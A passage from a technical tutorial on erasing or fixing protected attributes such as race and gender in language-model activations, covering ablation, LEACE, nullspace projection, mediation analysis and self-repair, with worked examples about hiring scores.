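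where N is the network's ordinary output and L, the loss, measures the difference between the two outputs. No other method whose replacement value is independent of the input can have a lower average loss. To see why, let g(a) be the average loss with the constant a. A method that draws its value at random has an average loss equal to an average of g(a) over the values it draws, and an average cannot be below the minimum.

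There is usually no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They tested 156 components of GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 17.7% of the loss with a randomly sampled value and 33.0% of the loss with the mean. The mean is optimal if the loss is squared error, the output is linear in the component, and the component's value is independent of the coefficients that multiply it.

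Optimal ablation can be a poor choice for removing an attribute, because it favors values that keep the outputs close to the original, biased ones. Zur's learned vector is instead trained to match the average of the model's two original outputs for each counterfactual pair. Neither target guarantees edit invariance, as the tent scorer from the last section shows. When the scorer's site is fixed at v, the score is S + v for applicants with A = 0 and S + v + tent(v) for those with A = 1. The table gives the mean squared error for each target when the groups are equally large.

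| v | Score, A = 0 | Score, A = 1 | Gap | Error from original scores | Error from pair averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | S + 0.2 | S + 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | S + 0.3 | S + 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | S + 0.5 | S + 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | S + 1 | S + 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Optimal ablation gives 0.3, which restores 60% of the original gap by letting the copy of A outside the site affect the score. Training on the pair averages gives 0.2, which restores 40%. The realised values 0 and 1 remove the gap but have larger errors on both measures. An engineer who learns a value should therefore penalise the gap within pairs or search only among values that leave no gap.

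### Activations outside the usual range

A fixed value that is common on its own can still produce an activation vector that no input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 5 around the origin. Putting the first coordinate of (5, 0) into (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle, about 7.1 from the centre. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem for every possible swap.

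Averaging can move an activation out of its usual range in the other direction. If natural activations lie on the circle, the midpoint of (5, 0) and (0, 5) is (2.5, 2.5), which is about 3.5 from the centre instead of 5. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar effect in a language model's internal estimate of a distribution's mean. Moving activations in a straight line between two group averages produced predictions far from any of the intended distributions, while moving them along the curve they lay on kept the predictions closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also proposes following the curve. Following a curve requires natural activations between the endpoints, which an attribute with two separate clusters may not have.

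Experiments confirm that edited activations often differ from natural ones. The study with the circle example tested three methods on language models: adding a difference in means, distributed alignment search, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions. All three produced activations further from the natural distribution than a comparison sample of natural activations. A later survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), reports that when autoencoders were used to erase a concept at the median strength, 44.7% to 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside the unmodified distribution, depending on the autoencoder.

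Some edits keep activations within their usual range. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), edited activations in Gemma 3 were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals and pointed in almost the same direction, differing from them about as much as natural activations differ from one another. Replacing the activation at one token position recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence. An equally unusual replacement at the next position recovered none, so the effect at the first position was not a general result of disturbing the model.

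An edit can also seem harmless in one context and change the output in another, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows. In its example, an edited activation receives the expected label when a second input is below 0.75. When that input is between 0.75 and 1, the activation receives a different label, which no natural activation would receive in that range. An engineer should therefore test a fixed value with different job descriptions and instructions as well as different applicants.

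*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags unusual activations automatically. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ))

where μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. By default the library flags values of D above 2, and treats a flagged edit as a possible problem if it changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference. This threshold would be far too low for a full activation vector, because the average of D² over natural activations equals the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, a typical natural activation has a D of about 32. Comparing edited activations with the distances of natural ones avoids this error.

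Researchers can also train the alignment to keep edited activations close to natural ones. The study with the circle example adds a penalty for the distance between an edited vector and the average of natural vectors with the same values of the causal variables. On artificial data, this reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering interchange accuracy. The penalty can be used when the attribute is fixed at one group's value, but not directly when it is fixed at the midpoint, because no applicant has an attribute of one half.

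### Fixing two attributes at once

An employer may want to fix race and gender together. Karvonen and Marks calculate a correction for each direction from the original activation and subtract both:

h′ = h − (h · u₁ − b₁)u₁ − (h · u₂ − b₂)u₂

Taking the dot product with u₁, and using u₁ · u₁ = 1, gives

h′ · u₁ = h · u₁ − (h · u₁ − b₁) − (h · u₂ − b₂)(u₁ · u₂)

= b₁ − (h · u₂ − b₂)(u₁ · u₂)

The amount along u₁ therefore differs from its target by (h · u₂ − b₂)(u₁ · u₂). This error is zero for every applicant if the two directions are perpendicular, but computing them as differences in means does not guarantee that. If they are not perpendicular, the error varies with h · u₂, so information about gender enters the race direction.

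Let u₁ = (1, 0) be the direction for race and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) the direction for gender, and let both targets be 3. Two applicants have the value 4 for race, but their values for gender are 4 and 2.

| Applicant | h | After subtracting both corrections | Amount along u₁ | Amount along u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender value 4 | (4, 2) | (2.4, 1.2) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Gender value 2 | (4, −0.5) | (3.6, 0.3) | 3.6 | 2.4 |

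The edit removes the difference of 2 along the gender direction but creates a difference of 1.2 along the race direction. If later layers use the race direction, this new difference can lead to different scores for two applicants who differ only in gender.

The repair is to calculate the two corrections jointly. Let U be the matrix with columns u₁ and u₂, and let b be the vector of targets. The Gram matrix G = UᵀU contains the dot products of the directions with one another. The corrected edit is

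h′ = h − U G⁻¹(Uᵀh − b)

and it reaches both targets exactly, since

Uᵀh′ = Uᵀh − G G⁻¹(Uᵀh − b) = b

This is the general edit with P = U G⁻¹Uᵀ. In the example, both applicants' activations become (3, 1.5), which extends 3 units along each direction. They are identical only because the example has two dimensions. In a larger network, the part of each activation outside the plane of u₁ and u₂ would not change.

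*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the Gram matrix G to measure how much steering along one direction affects others. It summarises the overlap with G's condition number, which is 1 for perpendicular directions and grows as they get closer to parallel. For two directions it equals (1 + |c|)/(1 − |c|), where c = u₁ · u₂, so it is 4 in the example. If c is close to 1 or −1, G⁻¹ has very large entries, and the joint edit can push activations far outside their usual range.

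*CASteer* (2025), a method for removing concepts from image generators, makes the directions perpendicular before using them. This procedure, called Gram–Schmidt, replaces u₂ with the part of it at right angles to u₁, scaled to length 1:

w = (u₂ − c u₁)/√(1 − c²)

The target for w must then be (b₂ − c b₁)/√(1 − c²). In the example, w = (0, 1) and its target is 1.5, so the result is again (3, 1.5). If the engineer leaves the target at 3 instead of converting it, the amount along u₂ becomes 4.2 rather than the intended 3. This error is the same for every applicant, so it does not let one attribute leak into the direction for the other.

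## Erasing the attribute's directions instead of fixing a value

Engineers fix a value to stop the attribute from affecting the output, while they erase directions so that a classifier can no longer recover the attribute from the activations. The two edits overlap, because a classifier can't infer the attribute from a value that is the same for everyone. But erasure has to cover the whole activation vector, including directions that don't affect later layers. Researchers also judge erasure by how well a classifier recovers the attribute across a population, not by the network's outputs on a counterfactual pair.

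Erasure began with word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Researchers first subtracted a few hand-picked directions, such as the one from "she" to "he". Others then found that the edited vectors still contained information about gender.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked directions with learned ones. For an attribute with two values, their method has three steps:

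1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (h · w)w, so that the amount along w is zero for everyone.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common group.

The vectors at right angles to w form the classifier's nullspace, hence the method's name, iterative nullspace projection. Each round is a fixed-value intervention with the value zero and removes one dimension. In a trained network, Ravfogel and colleagues apply the edit just before the final layer and then retrain only that layer.

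One round is rarely enough. If the group means differ by d, then after the first round they differ by d − (d · w)w, which is zero only if w is parallel to d. A classifier's weights usually aren't parallel to d, so the next classifier can still use the remaining difference.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on vectors for 7,500 words associated with men, 7,500 associated with women and 7,500 neutral words. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

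*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared those 35 rounds with a single projection that removes the direction d itself. It reports that the single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed other relations between words less.

### Equal means and LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* why one projection can be enough. They proved that no linear predictor of the attribute can have a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever convex loss is used, if and only if every group has the same mean activation. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the individual predictions' losses. Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, is an example.

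Suppose first that every group has the same mean activation. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss within a group is at least the loss of its average prediction for that group. This average prediction equals the predictor's output at the group's mean activation, so it is the same for every group. Always guessing that value therefore does at least as well as the linear predictor.

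Now suppose that the means differ, and start logistic regression from the best constant guess, which is the share p of people in group 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is then

average of (p − A)h = −p(1 − p)d

This is not zero, so a small change of the weights in the direction of d lowers the loss.

The theorem gives a simple test for any edit of the form h′ = Mh + c. The edit changes the difference between the group means from d to Md, so it protects the attribute from linear predictors exactly when Md = 0. Many edits pass. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average, in squared distance:

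h′ = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean and W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by W "whitens" the activations, which means that they vary equally in every direction. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened difference Wd, and W⁻¹ undoes the whitening. (If the activations don't vary at all in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) For an attribute with two values the formula simplifies to

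h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · d)] d, where w = Σ⁻¹d

The edit moves each activation along d until the amount w · h reaches its overall average. LEACE is therefore a kind of fixed-value intervention that fixes the amount along one direction, w, by moving the activation along another, d.

### Erasure in the world with unequal schools

In the imaginary world where S = U − 2A, let a layer hold S and A in two units, with groups of equal size. The group means are (5.5, 0) and (3.5, 1), so d = (−2, 1) and μ = (4.5, 0.5). The variance of S is 9.25, the variance of A is 0.25 and their covariance is −0.5, which gives w = (0, 4). LEACE then computes

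h′ = (S, A) − (A − 1/2)(−2, 1) = (S + 2A − 1, 1/2) = (U − 1, 1/2)

Both group means become (4.5, 0.5). In this example, even a non-linear classifier can recover nothing about A, because U is independent of A. The table again shows the applicant with ability 7 and A = 1.

| Version of the application | Layer before | A held at 0 | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (6, 0.5) |
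| Only the signal of A edited | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (4, 0.5) |
| Had A been 0 from birth | (7, 0) | (7, 0) | (6, 0.5) |

Holding A at 0 makes the first two rows equal, while LEACE makes the first and third equal. Suppose the later layers use only the first unit, so the score is S and the network is edit-invariant. After LEACE, the same two applications score 6 and 4, so editing the signal of A now changes the score, although nobody can decode A from the layer. The score is now counterfactually fair and satisfies parity. If the later layers compute S + 2A instead, LEACE changes no scores, whereas holding A at 0 removes the correction for worse schools.

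Projecting out d orthogonally also equalises the means, but it changes the representation more than LEACE does. The first unit then varies only a fifth as much with ability. Even if the projection leaves the overall mean in place, the average squared change is 7.85, compared with 1.25 for LEACE.

### A direction that does not equalise the means

The direction u that Karvonen and Marks use is d with each entry divided by a standard deviation, so their edit does not generally pass this test. The difference that it leaves between the group means is

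d − (d · u)u

and this is zero only if the standard deviation is the same in every unit where the groups differ.

Suppose d = (4, 6) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The rescaled difference is (4, 3), so u = (0.8, 0.6) and d · u = 6.8. After the edit, the means still differ by (4, 6) − 6.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.44, 1.92). This is a third as long as the original difference, and a linear classifier can use it to predict the attribute. The group that had the higher average in the first unit now has the lower one.

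LEACE whitens the activations, removes the direction and undoes the whitening, while Karvonen and Marks rescale only the direction. If they also rescaled the activations and undid the rescaling afterwards, the edit would move each activation along d, and the means would be equal. In the example, the edit would be

h′ = h − [(4h₁ + 1.5h₂ − b) / 25] d

where b is the average of 4h₁ + 1.5h₂ at the two group means.

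Karvonen and Marks edit every layer, but each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer, so means calculated from the unedited network may no longer apply. To account for this, Belrose and colleagues calculate LEACE for the first layer, run the edited activations through the next layer, and calculate LEACE again there. Karvonen and Marks do not describe such a step.

Neither point shows that their edit failed. They wanted to change decisions, not to prevent decoding, and the gaps in interview rates did shrink. Any remaining difference between the means affects a decision only if later layers use it.

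### What linear erasure leaves behind

Groups with equal means can still differ in other ways. Suppose that after erasure one unit is −1 or 1, equally often, for people in group 0, and always 0 for people in group 1. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But two ReLU units in the next layer can compute

ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h)

which is 1 for everyone in group 0 and 0 for everyone in group 1. A network's later layers are non-linear, so protection from linear predictors doesn't stop the network from using the attribute.

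The theorem does not even cover every use of a linear score. If an employer interviews everyone for whom this unit exceeds 0.5, half of group 0 gets an interview and nobody in group 1 does. Belrose and colleagues show that equal means give every linear score the same average in each group, which is weaker than demographic parity. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about rankings. Suppose the unit is −1 for two thirds of group 0, 2 for the rest of group 0, and 0 for everyone in group 1. The means are equal, but if we pair each person in group 0 with each person in group 1, the person from group 1 ranks higher in two thirds of the pairs.

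An attribute can also be hidden in a whole population and visible within a profession. Suppose that 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are doctors, with the shares reversed for men, and that one unit has these values:

| | Nurses | Doctors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Men | 4 | −1 | 0 |

The overall means are equal, but anyone who knows a person's profession can infer that person's gender from the unit. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore recommend training the classifier in each round on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

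This may help explain a result of Belrose and colleagues, who used LEACE to erase gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier trained before the erasure to predict each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Within a profession, the typical gap between how often it was right for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened to 0.158.

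### Losing information about the task

Erasure can also remove information the network should keep. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that, when a representation has separate features for the task and the attribute, a classifier trained to predict the attribute may put weight on the task features even if the attribute's own features predict it perfectly. This happens when the task features also separate the groups among the people who are hardest to classify, because using both kinds of feature leaves a wider margin between the groups.

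Projecting out the direction that such a classifier learns moves part of the attribute into the task features, so a network that ignored gender can start to use it. This happened in an earlier example, where removing a direction that mixed gender with qualifications changed the unbiased score s to (s − g)/2.

Kumar and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection on classifiers that they had trained not to use the attribute, so a good erasure method should have left them unchanged. In a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance. On a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy also fell to chance whenever the attribute was correlated with the task. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because the classifier in the synthetic task had become sensitive to the attribute by the time its accuracy began to drop. The attribute was sentence length,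 which agreed with the label 80% of the time, and changing the length at that point shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%.

LEACE trains no classifier, but it cannot avoid this problem either. It equalises the groups' means, so if men and women differ on average in a task feature, it must change that feature for somebody. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a later variant, SPLINCE, that equalises the means while keeping the covariance between the representation and the task label. That covariance is only a summary of the task information, so individuals' values can still change.

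### Amnesic probing

Erasure can also test whether a network uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased the property from a layer, ran the rest of the network and measured how much worse it performed. They applied iterative nullspace projection to BERT's last hidden layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word, compared with about 94% of the time before erasure.

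Any large edit can damage a network, so they compared each erasure with the removal of an equal number of random directions.

| Property | Classifier's accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
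| Type of name, such as a person | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last row is a clear example of a property that a classifier can decode but the model does not seem to depend on at this layer. Across all six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, there was almost no correlation between how easy a property was to decode and how much erasing it affected the model. We can learn little from the first row, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins the model.

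A second control tests whether the erasure removed only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its later part. Word accuracy recovered fully, to 97.3%, for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case the erasure had also removed other useful information.

The objection of Kumar and colleagues still applies despite the random control, because random directions seldom coincide with the task features, whereas the directions learned by a classifier trained on a correlated attribute tend to. In their experiments, erasure lowered the accuracy of classifiers that did not use the attribute, so amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that they did. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech test layer by layer. Iterative nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and had its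 largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

The estimated importance of a property therefore depends on the eraser. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that doesn't account for correlations between activations. Removing random directions had no effect. A small effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the property either, since the eraser may have left a non-linear trace that the network still uses.

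### Counterfactual representations

Another way to measure an attribute's effect is to build a second version of the representation for comparison. In *CausaLM*, published in 2021, Feder, Oved and colleagues gave BERT an extra stage of training to make a chosen concept unpredictable from its representations while keeping other concepts predictable. They then compared the predictions of classifiers built on the original and the altered model. Elazar and colleagues argue against this kind of adversarial training, in which the model competes against a classifier, because it changes the model under study and does not remove all the information about the concept.

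One can also convert an activation from one group to the other. The simplest method adds d to the activations of everyone in group 0, so that their mean matches group 1's. This is exact in the world with unequal schools, where an applicant with ability U goes from (U, 0) to (U − 2, 1), the activation the same person would have had in group 1. Elsewhere it matches only the mean. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that methods of this type, including those that also match the groups' covariances, do not guarantee the correct counterfactual for an individual.

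### Non-linear erasure and its limits

Early attempts at non-linear erasure adapted the linear methods. *Shielded Representations* (2023), for example, replaced the linear classifiers of iterative nullspace projection with neural networks and used their gradients to decide how to move each activation. Other researchers used kernel methods, which map the activations into a larger space with a fixed non-linear function, and erased the attribute linearly there. This hides the attribute only from linear classifiers in that space. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the general problem of non-linear erasure largely open.

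Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, minimise a measure of dependence instead of defeating one classifier at a time. For n people they compute

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KCLC)

where K records how similar each pair of people is in their edited representations, L records how similar they are in the attribute, and C subtracts averages. The value is high if people with similar representations tend to share the attribute. With suitable measures of similarity and unlimited data, it is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Akbari and colleagues reduce it over many small steps while trying to preserve what the task needs. They found that erasure cost less task performance when the representations came from more capable models.

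*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much any method can keep. Let X be the original activation and Z the edited one, let I measure the information that two quantities share, and let H(X | A) be the information in X that remains for someone who already knows A. If the eraser sees only X, and Z is independent of A, then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; X, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) = I(Z; X | A) ≤ H(X | A)

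The first equality holds because Z depends on A only through X, and the third because I(Z; A) = 0. The paper constructs erasers that reach this limit if the groups' distributions are the same up to a relabelling of the activations. It assumes that the number of possible activations is finite and that no activation occurs in both groups. On synthetic data, iterative nullspace projection and LEACE kept much of the information, but some information about the attribute remained. Two earlier non-linear methods erased the attribute but also removed most of the other information.

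Simai and colleagues train a network that aims for the same limit. An encoder turns X into Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and A. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a multiple of HSIC. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of A, then Z keeps as much information about X as any deterministic eraser could. The proof assumes that X is determined by A and other information independent of A. On the biographies, their method gave a better trade-off between hiding gender and predicting profession than Akbari and colleagues' method, even though it didn't use the profession labels.

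Keeping the maximum amount of information is not the same as keeping people comparable. Suppose there are four equally likely activations: x₁ for unqualified and x₂ for qualified applicants in group 0, and x₃ for unqualified and x₄ for qualified applicants in group 1. X contains two bits of information, and perfect erasure can keep one. Both of these erasers do so:

| Eraser | Activations that become z₁ | Activations that become z₂ |
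|---|---|---|
| First | x₁ and x₃ | x₂ and x₄ |
| Second | x₁ and x₄ | x₂ and x₃ |

The second eraser gives qualified applicants in one group the same representation as unqualified applicants in the other. It satisfies both of Simai and colleagues' conditions, since a decoder that knows the group can recover X exactly. But if the decoder receives the other value of the attribute, it turns a qualified applicant into an unqualified one. The two conditions alone therefore do not guarantee exact conversion between groups, although Simai and colleagues present it as a by-product. Their experiments show good conversions in practice.

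Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training also cannot guarantee that the conditions hold, so they check the result with new non-linear classifiers. If these classifiers fail to decode the attribute, that is evidence of erasure but not proof, because a representation could in principle contain the attribute in an encrypted form that no practical classifier could read, as Belrose and colleagues point out. They conjecture that protecting an attribute from every non-linear classifier requires either destroying other information or knowing in detail how the data arose.

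## Other routes from the attribute to the output

Fixing a value and erasing a direction both change only the activations at the chosen site. A language model has many layers and token positions, and the attribute can usually reach the output through several of them. An engineer therefore needs a set of sites that covers every route, and a way to check that no route was missed.

### The blocking requirement

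A path in a causal model is a chain of arrows leading from one variable to another. Suppose the two inputs in a counterfactual pair differ only in certain tokens, such as the applicant's name. The fixed sites block the attribute if every path from these tokens to the output passes through at least one of those sites.

Blocking guarantees edit invariance, whatever values the engineer chooses. A variable is exposed if some path from the differing tokens to it contains no fixed site. Every unexposed variable is either fixed, a shared part of the input, or a function of other unexposed variables only, so by induction over the layers it has the same value for both applications. Blocking makes the output unexposed, so both applications get the same score. The proof doesn't assume that the alignment is perfect or that the chosen values are realised.

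Information about an applicant's qualifications travels along the same paths as the attribute. A transformer computes its answer from the final vector at the last token, so fixing that whole vector blocks the attribute but gives every applicant the same score. Engineers avoid this by fixing only a subspace, which leaves the rest of the vector as an open path. Strict blocking is then impossible, and the practical requirement is that no open path carries a difference between the two applications. Only experiments can show whether a trained network meets this requirement.

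### Following a name through a transformer

In an experiment by Nguyen and Tan, the prompt asks whether a named university should admit a named applicant. It then lists the applicant's grades, clubs and recommendation letters, and ends by asking for "Yes" or "No". The model, Gemma 2B, has 18 layers. Nguyen and Tan edited a race subspace at the last token in layer 10, where interchange interventions had been most accurate (85%).

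By layer 10, attention has copied information about the name to the last token, and the edit overwrites the part of it in the race subspace. But the vector at the name's position still encodes the name, and attention in later layers can copy that information to the last token again, either directly from the name or from any position in between that picked it up earlier. Positions before the name contain no information about it, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

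Editing one position can miss most of the routes, as a simplified example shows. Suppose there are three positions (the name, the university and the last token), and that in each of 18 layers information either stays where it is or moves to a later position. Each path is determined by the layer where it leaves the name and the same or later layer where it reaches the last token, which gives 18 × 19 / 2 = 171 paths. Only 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 of them reach the last token by layer 10, so fixing that token's whole vector at layer 10 leaves 116 open. Fixing the vectors at all three positions at layer 10 blocks every path.

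Nguyen and Tan measured bias by how much the decision varied across four races for the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. Averaging the race subspace at the last token lowered the score from 13.54 to 5.75. The remaining bias could come from race affecting the decision through other routes, or from the imperfect alignment between the subspace and race.

Words other than the name may also signal the attribute, even if they don't describe the applicant. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gives language models prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is", and finds that the mention of koalas influences the answer about Michael. A referee's name or a former employer might affect an applicant's score in the same way. Writing style is even harder to tie to a particular position in the prompt. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compares 1,034 pairs of prompts written in styles associated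 with women and with men. Copying activations between the prompts in a pair changed the model's next-token predictions most in early layers, so the style had an effect even without a name to edit.

### One position, all positions or every layer

If an engineer fixes whole vectors, all positions at one layer are enough. If the engineer fixes only a direction u, later layers may work out the attribute again from information outside u, such as the spelling of the name. Suppose the score is S plus four contributions from A:

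- 0.5A, which the last token already holds along u at layer 10;
- 0.3A, which attention in layer 11 copies from the direction u at the name's position;
- 0.1A, which layer 12 infers from the spelling, held elsewhere in the last token's vector, and adds along u;
- 0.1A, which the final step infers directly from the spelling.

| Where the engineer fixes the amount along u | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
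| Nowhere | 1 |
| Last position, layer 10 | 0.5 |
| All positions, layer 10 | 0.2 |
| All positions, every layer | 0.1 |

Editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks do, also removes the attribute when the network recomputes it along u. It does not remove effects of the attribute that reach the output without passing through u, and each additional edit risks disturbing information about qualifications.

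### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen site, called the mediator, and how much goes around it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to gender bias in GPT-2. In one of their examples, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time. The measure of bias, y, is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by that of the other, here 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises y to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

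total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

For a mediator Z, two further quantities mix the two runs:

natural direct effect = y(man, with Z from "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, with Z from "man") / y(nurse) − 1

The indirect effect is the change in the output produced by an interchange intervention on Z, and the direct effect is the effect the attribute still has on the output when Z does not change. Intervening on Z can remove the attribute's entire effect only if the direct effect is zero.

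A large indirect effect through a site does not guarantee that fixing that site will remove the attribute's effect. Suppose a network stores A at two sites and the score is S + max(A₁, A₂). For an applicant with A = 0, setting A₁ to 1 adds one point, so the indirect effect through A₁, measured as a difference, equals the total effect. But changing the name while holding A₁ at 0 also adds one point, through A₂. This is the direct effect, and it means that fixing A₁ at 0 would leave the total effect unchanged. The direct and indirect effects add up to 2, twice the total effect. A sum well above the total effect suggests that the network stores duplicate copies of the attribute.

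Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions and studied the neurons at the profession word. They compared prompts in which a word like "nurse" was replaced with one like "man". These words differ in more than gender, so the prompts are not a counterfactual pair, and the measured effects also reflect the other differences. In GPT-2 small, changing 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as changing all of them, and 57% of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. The blocking requirement is equivalent to a direct effect of zero, which holds by definition when the mediator is all the neurons at the profession word, because the two prompts differ nowhere else.

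When neurons in GPT-2 small were tested one at a time, their indirect effects added up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce one another, and report that their results are robust to other measures of bias. However, part of the difference comes from measuring effects as proportional changes in a ratio, y. If each of 100 neurons independently multiplied y by 1.05, their separate effects would add up to 5, while their joint effect would be 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130. Either way, neurons with negligible individual effects can have a large effect together.

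One analysis of attention heads used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring". The mediators were the attention weights, which determine how much information a head takes from each earlier word. In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. Most of the other heads contributed little, and many reduced the effect.

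The direct and indirect effects for attention heads added up to roughly the total effect, so there was no sign of the duplication in the max example. A direct effect remained even when the mediator was the attention weights of all the heads. Vig and colleagues suggest that the representation of "he" may make some continuations more likely. Even with their attention weights fixed, the heads can still pass on information about a changed word.

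### Self-repair

Later components of a network can partly compensate for a disabled one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced an attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how later layers changed their contributions to the model's original answer.

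There were two kinds of compensation. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers that usually make the leading answer less likely did so less. At middle layers, the two together restored about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Past layer 13, compensation was smaller than the loss on average.

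Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon for single attention heads in several families of models. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's own contribution

If disabling a head removes a contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original contribution.

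These experiments measured support for the next token, not a gap between groups, and a component can restore a logit without restoring the attribute's effect. If everything that reaches a later component is the same for Emily and Lakisha, the component compensates equally for both, and their scores still match. Self-repair can bring back the gap only if the compensating component receives the attribute through a route the intervention did not block.

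A toy model of self-repair from McGrath and colleagues shows how this could happen. When the attribute A is the input, the output is y = x + f, where x normally equals A, and f is 0 if x equals A and otherwise equals A. If an engineer fixes x at 0, people with A = 0 still score 0 and people with A = 1 still score 1. An interchange intervention would reveal the problem, because giving someone with A = 1 the value x = 0 leaves the score at 1 instead of lowering it to 0. The proof for realised values assumes that every interchange succeeds, which is not the case here, so self-repair is not an exception to it.

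Fixing one of two opposing routes can reverse the gap. Suppose one component adds A to the score and another subtracts 0.7A, for an original gap of 0.3. If the second component gets A from the first one's output, fixing that output removes both effects. But if the second component gets A from the name token, fixing the first leaves a gap of −0.7, which is more than twice as large and favours the other group. The heads that reduced the gender effect in GPT-2 suggest that opposing contributions occur in trained models.

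A transformer can also partly compensate for a disabled head without another component taking over the head's function. Before producing its answer, the transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Disabling a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor shrinks and whatever remains is scaled up. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this makes up for 30% of a head's contribution, on average across many layers. The smaller divisor can also magnify a bias that an edit leaves behind. If the edit reduces the divisor from 10 to 8, a remaining gap of 0.3 grows to 0.375.

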